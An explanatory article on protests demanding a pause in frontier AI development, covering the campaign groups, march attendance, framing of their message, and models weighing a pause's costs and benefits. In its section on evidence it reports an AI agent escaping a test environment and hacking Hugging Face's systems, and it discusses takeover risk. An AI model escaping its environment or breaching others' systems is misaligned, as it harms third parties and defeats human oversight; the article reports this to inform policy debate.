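# Protests for a pause in frontier AI development, and the regulation that would follow one

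## What the protesters want paused, and how the protests began

Since 2023, activists in Europe and the United States have held marches, hunger strikes and walkouts against the development of more powerful AI. They usually demand a pause, in which companies would stop building systems more capable than today's best but keep running the ones they already have. The first protest took place outside a Microsoft office in Brussels in May 2023. By the autumn of 2026, a march in London could draw several hundred people, perhaps a thousand. By then, a coalition that included a nurses' union, climate groups and student organisations was also calling on Congress to "freeze" AI.

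The protesters want a pause in the development of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine its output for a given input. To train a model, the developer feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them, repeating the process on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. This computation is called a training run, and it produces a file that the developer can copy and run for customers.

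Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a training run. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), and for language models they commonly estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure appeals to people who draft pause proposals because a developer can work it out before a run begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. It remains a proxy. Better methods can get a stronger model out of the same computation.

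A pause on training runs would not affect models that have already been trained. Someone who uses a chatbot at work would notice nothing at first, and would see a difference only months later, when the next, stronger version did not come out. The names of some of the groups, such as Stop AI and Pull the Plug, suggest something more drastic, and the campaigners are touchy about the confusion. When the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, PauseAI supporters objected in the comments to the label "anti-AI". The newsletter amended the piece to make clear that the groups do not all oppose every form of AI.

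### The open letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause reached the public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* shortly after the release of GPT-4. The signatories asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, but did not explain how anyone would verify it. The signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI.

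The open letter called for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but there was no agreed measure of power. Within days, the institute's staff proposed one in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wrote that most researchers regarded the computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which they did not specify. They also wrote that the pause would affect only a very small pool of developers and would not ban AI research or apply to systems already on the market. As a precedent, they cited the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, on rules for continuing the work.

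The staff argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but they also conceded that the oversight they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" to arrange. A pause that lasted until the rules were ready might therefore be long enough for other countries to start catching up, and much of the later argument over pauses is about this problem.

No major developer paused in response, and no government imposed the moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A year later, the institute observed that the companies had instead spent vast sums on infrastructure to train even larger systems. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. A pause that began now would therefore leave in use models that the 2023 signatories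 had hoped to delay.

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and others thought the letter was sensationalist and said it drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short and argued for an indefinite halt. Protesters have since taken up both complaints, sometimes at the same march.

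### The campaign groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and named it after the letter. That month its volunteers protested outside Microsoft's premises in Brussels, because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In its notice of the protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not stop voluntarily, because they would lose ground to competitors, so governments would have to impose a pause. A government acting alone has the same reason not to go first, so the protesters demanded an international summit. PauseAI now has groups in more than 14 countries. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the Future of Life Institute has become PauseAI's largest single funder, and that PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, is a separate organisation.

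Stop AI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI over whether to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted civil disobedience, but PauseAI's rules forbid illegal action, and Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled them. They started Stop AI in 2024. In February 2025 police arrested three of its members, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group says it removed both founders later that year. One of them had allegedly assaulted a colleague in a dispute over abandoning nonviolence, and OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported threats. Stop AI's current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence. When a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and denied that the suspect had ever been a member, although he had posted in PauseAI's public chat and joined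 Stop AI's online forum.

The protesters next turned to hunger strikes. In September 2025 Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two others fasted outside Google DeepMind's in London, where Waite (2025) interviewed them for *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*. One of the London strikers, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, went on to lead Stop the AI Race. The campaign's single formal demand, which Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) takes from its website, is that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does so too. This conditional pause would require less of a company than the pause in the 2023 letter, since no company would have to stop first.

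Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. Despite its name, the group's main proposal is for legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported. It is more concerned than PauseAI with the harms of existing products. Lurken told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and that people need not choose between them. The two groups marched together in London in February 2026 on roughly that basis.

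Irreplaceable is the newest of the campaigns and has the widest set of allies. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026 to win federal legislation. Its website lists its goals as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", meaning that it wants public control and a share of the economic gains as well as a halt to dangerous systems. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners in its Freeze AI coalition, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. In November its education fund and three other organisations sued in San Francisco, asking the court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Such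 an order would go further than a halt to training runs, because it would also block the release of finished models.

Some critics doubt that Irreplaceable is a grassroots group. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article in the cryptocurrency outlet Protos, reported that the group was offering organisers $2,000 a week, named no donors on its public pages and shared a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Paid organisers are common in American campaigning. The undisclosed donors are a more serious concern, especially because the group complains that a few rich people are making decisions for everyone else.

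The word "freeze" comes from the movement against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* recounts how Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying any further nuclear weapons. A little over two years later, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York in support. Like an AI pause, Forsberg's freeze would have left what already existed in place. But it would have bound both superpowers, whereas the walkout of October 2026 was an appeal to Congress.

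### Dates and numbers

Attendance figures for the AI protests come mostly from organisers and reporters' estimates, and they sometimes disagree. For the London march of 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 people. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and relayed Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. These counts are compatible, because the day included a discussion assembly after the march. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's account, gives the turnout as "thousands", which is hard to believe because the organisers themselves claimed far fewer.

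The size of the 21 November march is harder to establish. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) reports roughly 1,000 people, while Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports "hundreds". "Hundreds" could describe a crowd of 900, so the two counts may be close, but 1,000 is best treated as the upper figure.

Only local counts are available for the walkout of 20 October. KQED found about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one campus, SUNY Purchase. Organisers expected more than 50 locations, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. The national total would be one or two thousand people if those two sites were typical, but they may well not have been.

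The remaining entries in the table come from Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), which covers the September march, and News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), which covers the one on 5 December.

| Date | Place | Attendance | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | No count in PauseAI's advance notice | An international summit and a government-imposed pause |
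| September 2025 | San Francisco and London, hunger strikes | Three strikers, according to Transformer | An end to the race to build superhuman AI |
| 28 February 2026 | London, from OpenAI to Google and Meta | PauseAI: more than 300. Transformer: 300 at peak; 500 over the day, from Pull the Plug | Chief executives should publicly back a pause |
| March 2026 | San Francisco, from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200, the organiser's figure in Financial Express | A conditional pause |
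| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Financial Express: about 400 | A conditional pause |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall | Africanews: dozens | A pause until safeguards and international rules exist; a global treaty |
| 20 October 2026 | United States, walkout | No national count; KQED: about two dozen in San Francisco | A freeze until the public has a say, a share of the benefits and better protection |
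| 21 November 2026 | London | ETV Bharat: roughly 1,000. Yeni Şafak: hundreds | A pause in developing advanced AI, and tighter regulation |
| 5 December 2026 | London, from the BBC to Downing Street | A News: hundreds | "People-led regulation"; a pause in data centre expansion |

Protests in London have grown. Transformer reported that a few dozen people attended a PauseAI protest there in the summer of 2025. Some 300 people protested the following February, and at least several hundred did in November. But in San Francisco, the crowd doubled between March and July 2026, then fell to dozens in September and about two dozen in October. The day of the week may partly explain the drop, since the July march was on a Saturday and the two later protests were on a Thursday and a Tuesday.

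The protesters did not all want the same thing stopped. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quotes an organiser of the October rally in downtown Denver, who said the protesters wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres. Students at Florida A&M were mainly worried about surveillance. The London march of 5 December had more than 30 partner organisations, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026), and some of them had come to oppose particular building projects. Data centres run existing models as well as training new ones, so halting their construction would limit both activities, but it would not forbid training in the centres already built. Someone could therefore march against data centre construction in December without having a view on the pause that PauseAI had marched for two weeks earlier.

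## Why the campaigns want a pause, and how they describe the gap between AI and the law

Most of the groups that want a pause rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI systems more capable than today's may escape human control.
2. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this.
3. AI systems improve faster than governments can make laws for them.
4. Competition stops any one developer from slowing down.
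5. Developers therefore need to halt together, to gain time for research and legislation.

Alignment is the unsolved problem of making an AI system reliably do what people want, even when it is more capable than they are. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, a list of ten claims that every chapter must adopt, adds two forecasts that make the argument urgent. PauseAI expects that someone will probably build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all fields, within a decade, and that researchers will very likely not solve alignment in that time.

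The list ends with a call for citizens, policymakers and international bodies to make an informed decision about the future of AI, not with a demand for a pause. That demand comes from a separate proposal, in which PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4 until people know how to make such systems safe and subject to democratic control. A person could accept all ten claims and still want a different policy, so the campaigns need a further argument that the danger justifies a pause.

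### Evidence and judgement

Campaigners who warn about losing control of AI can now cite a real event. In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Experts disagree about what the incident means. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward's reading still fits what alignment researchers worry about, which is a system that pursues the goal it was given by means that nobody wanted. But the incident does not show that an AI system could stop people from regaining control, which is what the campaigners fear most.

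Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, told Henrys that his company's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models (*Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*). If he is right, some of the danger comes from systems that a pause would leave in use, which complicates the campaigns' case.

The campaigners' best-known witnesses are two researchers who posted on X on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on pretraining (the stage in which a model absorbs most of its data) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press article, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic,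 agreed that AI could kill all humans and estimated the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Another well-informed researcher could put the chance at 1% or 50% without making an obvious mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, which gives the fullest text of both statements, he wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors.

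His other admission is stronger evidence. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Both men work in the field they were describing, and their employers would profit from a more optimistic account, so the claim that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence has good support. PauseAI's further claim, that nobody is likely to find out within ten years, is a guess about research that has not happened.

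The comparison between AI and the law combines an observation about politics with a technical forecast that depends heavily on recursive self-improvement. Analysts at Fudan University summarise Anthropic as reasoning that once AI systems can develop their successors, progress no longer has to wait for human researchers and could become too fast for governments to respond to.

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" was much closer than it had thought. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters involved now expect one to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be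 able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Their main evidence is an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and then extended several trends. Staff members' reports of their productivity gains gave a date in mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

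These are extrapolations from a few months of rapid change. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold, and the forecasters' most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer. They do not yet know why the model was wrong. Their dates have also swung widely. The group's April 2025 scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had moved its date to 2034, and Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

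Other observers moved in the same direction, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his newsletter TheZvi, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and warned against treating it as the baseline. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and had called for a pause. The exact year matters less to the campaigners than it may seem, because a government that takes three years to pass and enforce a law would be too late for a 2027 date and only just in time for a 2030 one.

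Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the July incident by complaining that AI was developing quickly "with no real regulations to keep us safe". The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned, according to Yeni Şafak, that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of slow policymaking in an essay of June 2026. The gap has other causes besides slowness. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. To the extent that lobbying keeps laws weak, the extra time from a pause would help lobbyists as well as legislators.

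The competitors themselves say that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. In July 2026 Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist and others signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that the signatories wanted society to have the option of gaining time, and warned of the competitive pressure on any company that tried to do so alone. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as people who understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Governments reason the same way. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

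Despite the competitive pressure, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the July incident without waiting for anyone else, Axios reports. A company can evidently make a short, partial halt after an alarming incident, but the competitors say they cannot risk a long one. Game theorists have studied why such races are hard to leave.

### From "risky" to "pause"

PauseAI argues in a flyer that nobody has a serious plan to safeguard humanity, so governments should enforce a worldwide pause. But people accept serious risks when the alternative is worse. A pause makes sense only if it reduces the danger by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and the largest possible drawback is delaying whatever good superintelligence might do.

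The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make the danger of superintelligence a serious subject, has made this objection most forcefully. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary death from disease and ageing, which he expects superintelligence to be able to postpone enormously. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

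His simplest model compares building superintelligence with never building it. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone, L₀ the number of years that people can expect to live without it, and L₁ the number they can expect if it goes well. Building it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, which is the same as p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom's assumptions imply that survivors would live more than thirty times as long as people can now expect to, and they put the limit for p at about 97%. If superintelligence would only double people's remaining lifespan, the limit would be 50%. The calculation leaves out, among other things, how people value very long lives and who gets them, so it is not a recommendation to accept a 97% risk. Bostrom adds more elaborate models that account for some of these factors.

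A temporary pause is a different case, because superintelligence would still be built, only later. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved all of them, an assumption that favors Bostrom's side. A one-year pause would then lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. It would still save more of them than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points, such as from Hubinger's 10% to 9.2%. So even for someone who cares only about people now alive, the case for a short pause depends on how much researchers could achieve in a year. A twenty-year pause that produced little progress would be far harder to defend.

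For many settings of Bostrom's models, the best course is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he has left out important considerations, including the view that humanity's survival matters beyond its effect on people now living. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will tolerate a much longer delay to avoid extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Haggstrom, who is 58, would presumably benefit if Bostrom were right, but he is more worried about surviving to 65.

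The benefit of a pause also depends on when it begins and what companies do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a scenario in which AI development takes off over a period of months, and measures how much a one-month pause would reduce cumulative hazard (H), the total risk added up over time. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H). A pause at the very start lowers H by 0.117 if companies keep their usual share of computation on safety, which multiplies that chance by about 1.12. If they also move their research computers into safety work, they learn about twice as fast and H falls by 0.255, which multiplies the chance by about 1.29.

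The later a pause starts, the smaller its benefit, and a pause that starts after roughly month 16 does harm. By then the current AI model is already dangerous, so a pause exposes people to it for longer, while little of the future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. A company that used its computers only to run existing AI models during the pause would learn at half the usual speed, and its pause would stop being beneficial if it started after month 14.8. On the other hand, stronger AI models might make later safety research more productive, a point taken from Bostrom. All these numbers come from one invented scenario, and nobody should plan around month 16. But the model does show that a demand for a "pause" or "freeze" leaves out how companies should use the freed computers. Unless they devote them to safety research, they may gain much less from the time than the campaigners hope.

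### Naming a problem and giving people a reason to march

Organisers cannot fit all this on a march's banners, so they have to choose what to include. Sociologists call this work framing. In their research review *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) distinguish three tasks. In diagnostic framing, activists name a problem and decide whom or what to blame. In prognostic framing, they propose a remedy. In motivational framing, they give people a reason to act together, since someone can agree with a diagnosis and a remedy and still stay at home.

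The table applies these distinctions to words that campaigners and marchers used in 2026.

| Words and place | The problem | The remedy | The reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop AI before it stops us", a banner in London (A News) | AI threatens people | Stop it, by unstated means | There is still time, but not much |
| "Do we trust them to protect our jobs?", a chant outside Meta (Transformer) | Technology companies have failed people before | None | Shared distrust; the crowd shouts "no!" |
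| "Freeze AI Now", the October walkout (Irreplaceable) | Chief executives decide the future of AI | A freeze | The public has a right to decide, and mass protest has worked before |
| "Nobody will win this race", a marcher in November (Yeni Şafak) | An "insane race" | A pause and international regulation | Everyone loses if it continues |

The campaigns put most of their effort into explaining the problem and the reason to act. This is normal for slogans, but the campaigners face a difficulty with motivation that the movement against nuclear weapons also faced. Benford found that 1980s activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They got round this by appealing to duty.

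PauseAI's organisers have reached much the same solution. Their *Communication Strategy* warns volunteers that dread makes people passive, and advises them to "inspire hope" by pointing out that countries have agreed to ban technologies before. The organisers also want each listener to feel personally responsible, because "there are no adults in the room right now". On the London march of 5 December, the banner "It's not too late to regulate" served the same purpose. Irreplaceable tells supporters that experts called the nuclear freeze naive until a million people marched, after which Washington and Moscow de-escalated. That account oversimplifies the marchers' influence, but it gives people a reason to take time off work to protest.

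### A race that nobody can leave

PauseAI's leaders prefer to describe the gap between AI and the law as a coordination failure. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that some company leaders and politicians stay in the race because they think leaving would make the outcome worse. Others, in their view, are reckless and will stop only if forced. A treaty that binds everyone would deal with both groups. PauseAI's volunteers learn to present this as humanity against AI rather than the United States against China.

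Benford and Snow report that the way activists diagnose a problem tends to limit the remedies that seem reasonable to them. This helps advocates of a treaty, because if the problem is a race, an obvious answer is for everyone to stop at once. But Bessent describes the same race and concludes that America must go faster. Da Rui and Fournes list the objection "West pauses, China wins" among the ways their movement could fail, and reply that they have never asked for a unilateral pause as a lasting solution. That answers the objection in principle, but a listener who accepts that there is a race and doubts that China would sign or obey a treaty will agree with Bessent.

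### The companies' own warnings

Peace groups in the 1980s liked to feature speakers who had worked in the defence establishment, such as the retired admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, because audiences find knowledgeable speakers more persuasive. AI campaigners have found plenty of similar speakers, some of whom still work for AI companies. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points*, a guide for spokespeople, recommends using the companies' own forecasts as a "credibility anchor". A marcher called Chris made a similar appeal in November, when he told the news agency Anadolu, in an interview carried by Yeni Şafak, that he knew his fears sounded like science fiction but that many experts shared them.

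Irreplaceable goes further and builds its walkout page around the quotations. The page lists Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Sam Altman and the researcher Leo Gao of OpenAI, and two senators under the heading "In their own words…". Hubinger's entry includes his 10% estimate but omits his remark that present models pose little risk and his belief that Anthropic is trying its best. It also omits his admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which would have helped the campaign more than the estimate does.

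Sceptics of this kind of evidence argue that companies that call their products dangerous are also advertising how powerful those products are. Coxon insisted that he was describing real fears and not a "marketing stunt". The objection is stronger against a company's prediction of human-level AI within a few years, which encourages investors, than against a company scientist's admission that nobody can control such a system, which is more likely to worry them. Campaigners who distrust the companies therefore have better grounds for quoting them on the state of alignment research than on how soon superintelligence will come, although PauseAI's guide relies on them mainly for the dates.

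PauseAI's guides also differ slightly on dates. Its communication strategy tells volunteers never to say that AI will reach human level in a given number of years, because nobody can predict the future. The guide for spokespeople tells them to say that "we may have less than a decade". The two are just about compatible, since "may" leaves room for doubt, but a hurried journalist is likely to report the number without the "may".

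### Decisions that nobody voted for

A third complaint is about who decides. At the December march, Ioan Marc Jones of Pull the Plug told reporters that the protesters wanted "people-led regulation" rather than rules shaped by big technology companies and their executives, according to A News. Irreplaceable's placards included "No CEO Should Decide Our Future". Coxon, from inside the industry, wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble from a private company's Slack, its staff chat program.

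The complaint that a few companies are deciding for everybody does not depend on any forecast. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is fifty years off, or that it would be harmless, can still make it. This is the easiest of the descriptions to defend, but it is also the least closely tied to a pause, because if a government consulted people, they might choose to go ahead. A campaigner who takes consent seriously can ask for a halt while the public decides, but cannot promise that the halt will continue afterwards.

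### Jobs, power bills and privacy

Many marchers already see the gap in ordinary life. Jacqueline, a bookkeeper on the December march, told ETV Bharat that AI was costing people their jobs and using up land and water while those at the top grew rich from it. On the February march, Transformer met a picture-book maker who had spent six hours on a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has said that his constituents are very worried about their electricity bills. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports his remark and notes that utilities do sometimes pass the cost of upgrades for data centres on to all their customers. Irreplaceable also raises privacy, complaining that companies are "surveilling our communities".

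Benford and Snow expect such complaints to mobilise people more easily than abstract ones, because they match everyday experience. PauseAI's organisers evidently agree, since they advise spokespeople to start with things listeners have already seen, such as AI that writes emails or replaces customer service staff, rather than with science fiction. A related hypothesis in Benford and Snow's review is that a campaign can reach more groups the more problems it covers, as long as people can see a plausible connection between them. Irreplaceable is a demanding test of this hypothesis, because its supporters refuse to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", which covers both zoning disputes and human extinction.

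The connection is weakest when it comes to the remedy, a pause. During a pause on training, an employer could keep replacing bookkeepers with today's models. A pause by itself wouldn't lower anyone's power bill either, since the data centres would still be running. PauseAI connects the two by predicting that the harms people already see will get worse as models become more powerful. That is plausible for jobs, and a pause could keep job losses from getting worse. But the bookkeeper was complaining about losses that have already begun, and for those she would need employment law or compensation.

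Some of the people who fear extinction dislike this broadening. Understanding AI reports that Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended the February march because of the risk of extinction, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and the mood generically left-wing and hostile to big tech. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British organisers call the same march a great success at joining two camps that had historically opposed each other. PauseAI's global leaders seek allies across the political mainstream, but they also fear being taken for Luddites and say they will keep their distance from general anti-AI sentiment, which is difficult on a march with Pull the Plug.

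### Why the remedy stays vague

The placard slogan "Freeze AI Now" does not specify whether the freeze would cover training runs, the release of finished models or the construction of data centres, or who would decide when it was over. "People-led regulation" identifies who should write the rules but not what they should contain. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, presented this vagueness as a strength in his speech in February. He told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

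Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs "one clear, defensible demand". They see the pause as a means to an end and say they would back a better means if it appeared. They describe a division of labour in which policy organisations work out the details and brief politicians, while the movement shows those politicians that voters care. They give the example of Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

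Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march of March 2026, told the newsletter Understanding AI that he had looked for a specific request that the leaders and employees of AI companies could support, rather than trying to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. He too left out the details of how a pause would work. In the newsletter's view, this helped him assemble a larger coalition. About 200 people came, while earlier AI safety protests in the United States had drawn closer to 25.

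People can march for a "pause" while wanting different things. Trazzi's campaign belongs to Irreplaceable's coalition but asks chief executives for a promise, whereas Irreplaceable objects to chief executives making the decision at all.

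## A pause by the companies, if every rival also pauses

Stop the AI Race asks the head of each major lab to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if all its major rivals worldwide "credibly" do the same. Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) gives the full wording. Sloan, a novelist, would not have joined a march against AI in general. He went because the protesters had an actual objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

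Michaël Trazzi made an early version of the demand during his hunger strike in September 2025. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reported that Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other labs also stopped. Trazzi thought that a coordinated pause would follow if enough leaders said the same publicly. The present version also covers development. This closes a large gap, because a company that stopped only its releases could keep training stronger models for its own use.

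A company that promises to pause if every rival also pauses can carry on as before unless they all agree. Anyone can tell whether an executive has made this promise, while it is hard to tell whether a company has met a demand for "responsible AI". Refusing would also be awkward for executives who say that only competition keeps them from slowing down, since the promise would apply only if their competitors paused too.

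Hassabis gave the most encouraging early answer. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Robert Wright's newsletter. The campaigners cite this reply on their website, although an executive can advocate a pause without committing the company to one.

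### Two companies and a promise

A small example from game theory shows when such a promise would work. Two companies each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and its chance of avoiding a disaster.

| The company's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

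Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. On average, pausing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Pausing is better when

1 + 3p > 2 + p, which is the same as p > ½.

A company should pause out of self-interest alone if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause too. Below 50%, it should race, even though both companies would be better off if both paused. Public promises could help a great deal by raising each company's estimate of that likelihood, which is roughly Trazzi's theory.

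A pause is harder to coordinate among more companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal discussed below, covers seven labs, so each has six rivals. If a single racing lab would completely spoil the pause and the labs decide independently, a company would have to think each rival about 89% likely to pause before it could expect a better than 50% chance that all six would. Amodei seems to have had a similar problem in mind at Davos. According to the protesters' event page, quoted in SFist (2026), he said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race.

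Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because a company that raced alone could capture most of the market. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is always 1 more than pausing. Even a company that was certain its rival would pause would do better by breaking its own promise. The rival can work this out too, so the promises fail. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI industry.

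Which set of numbers is more realistic depends partly on how dangerous the executives think AI is. An executive who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers, sees little to gain from building it first, while one who expects to control and sell it sees an enormous gain. The promise is therefore most reliable from executives who already share the protesters' fears and so least need persuading.

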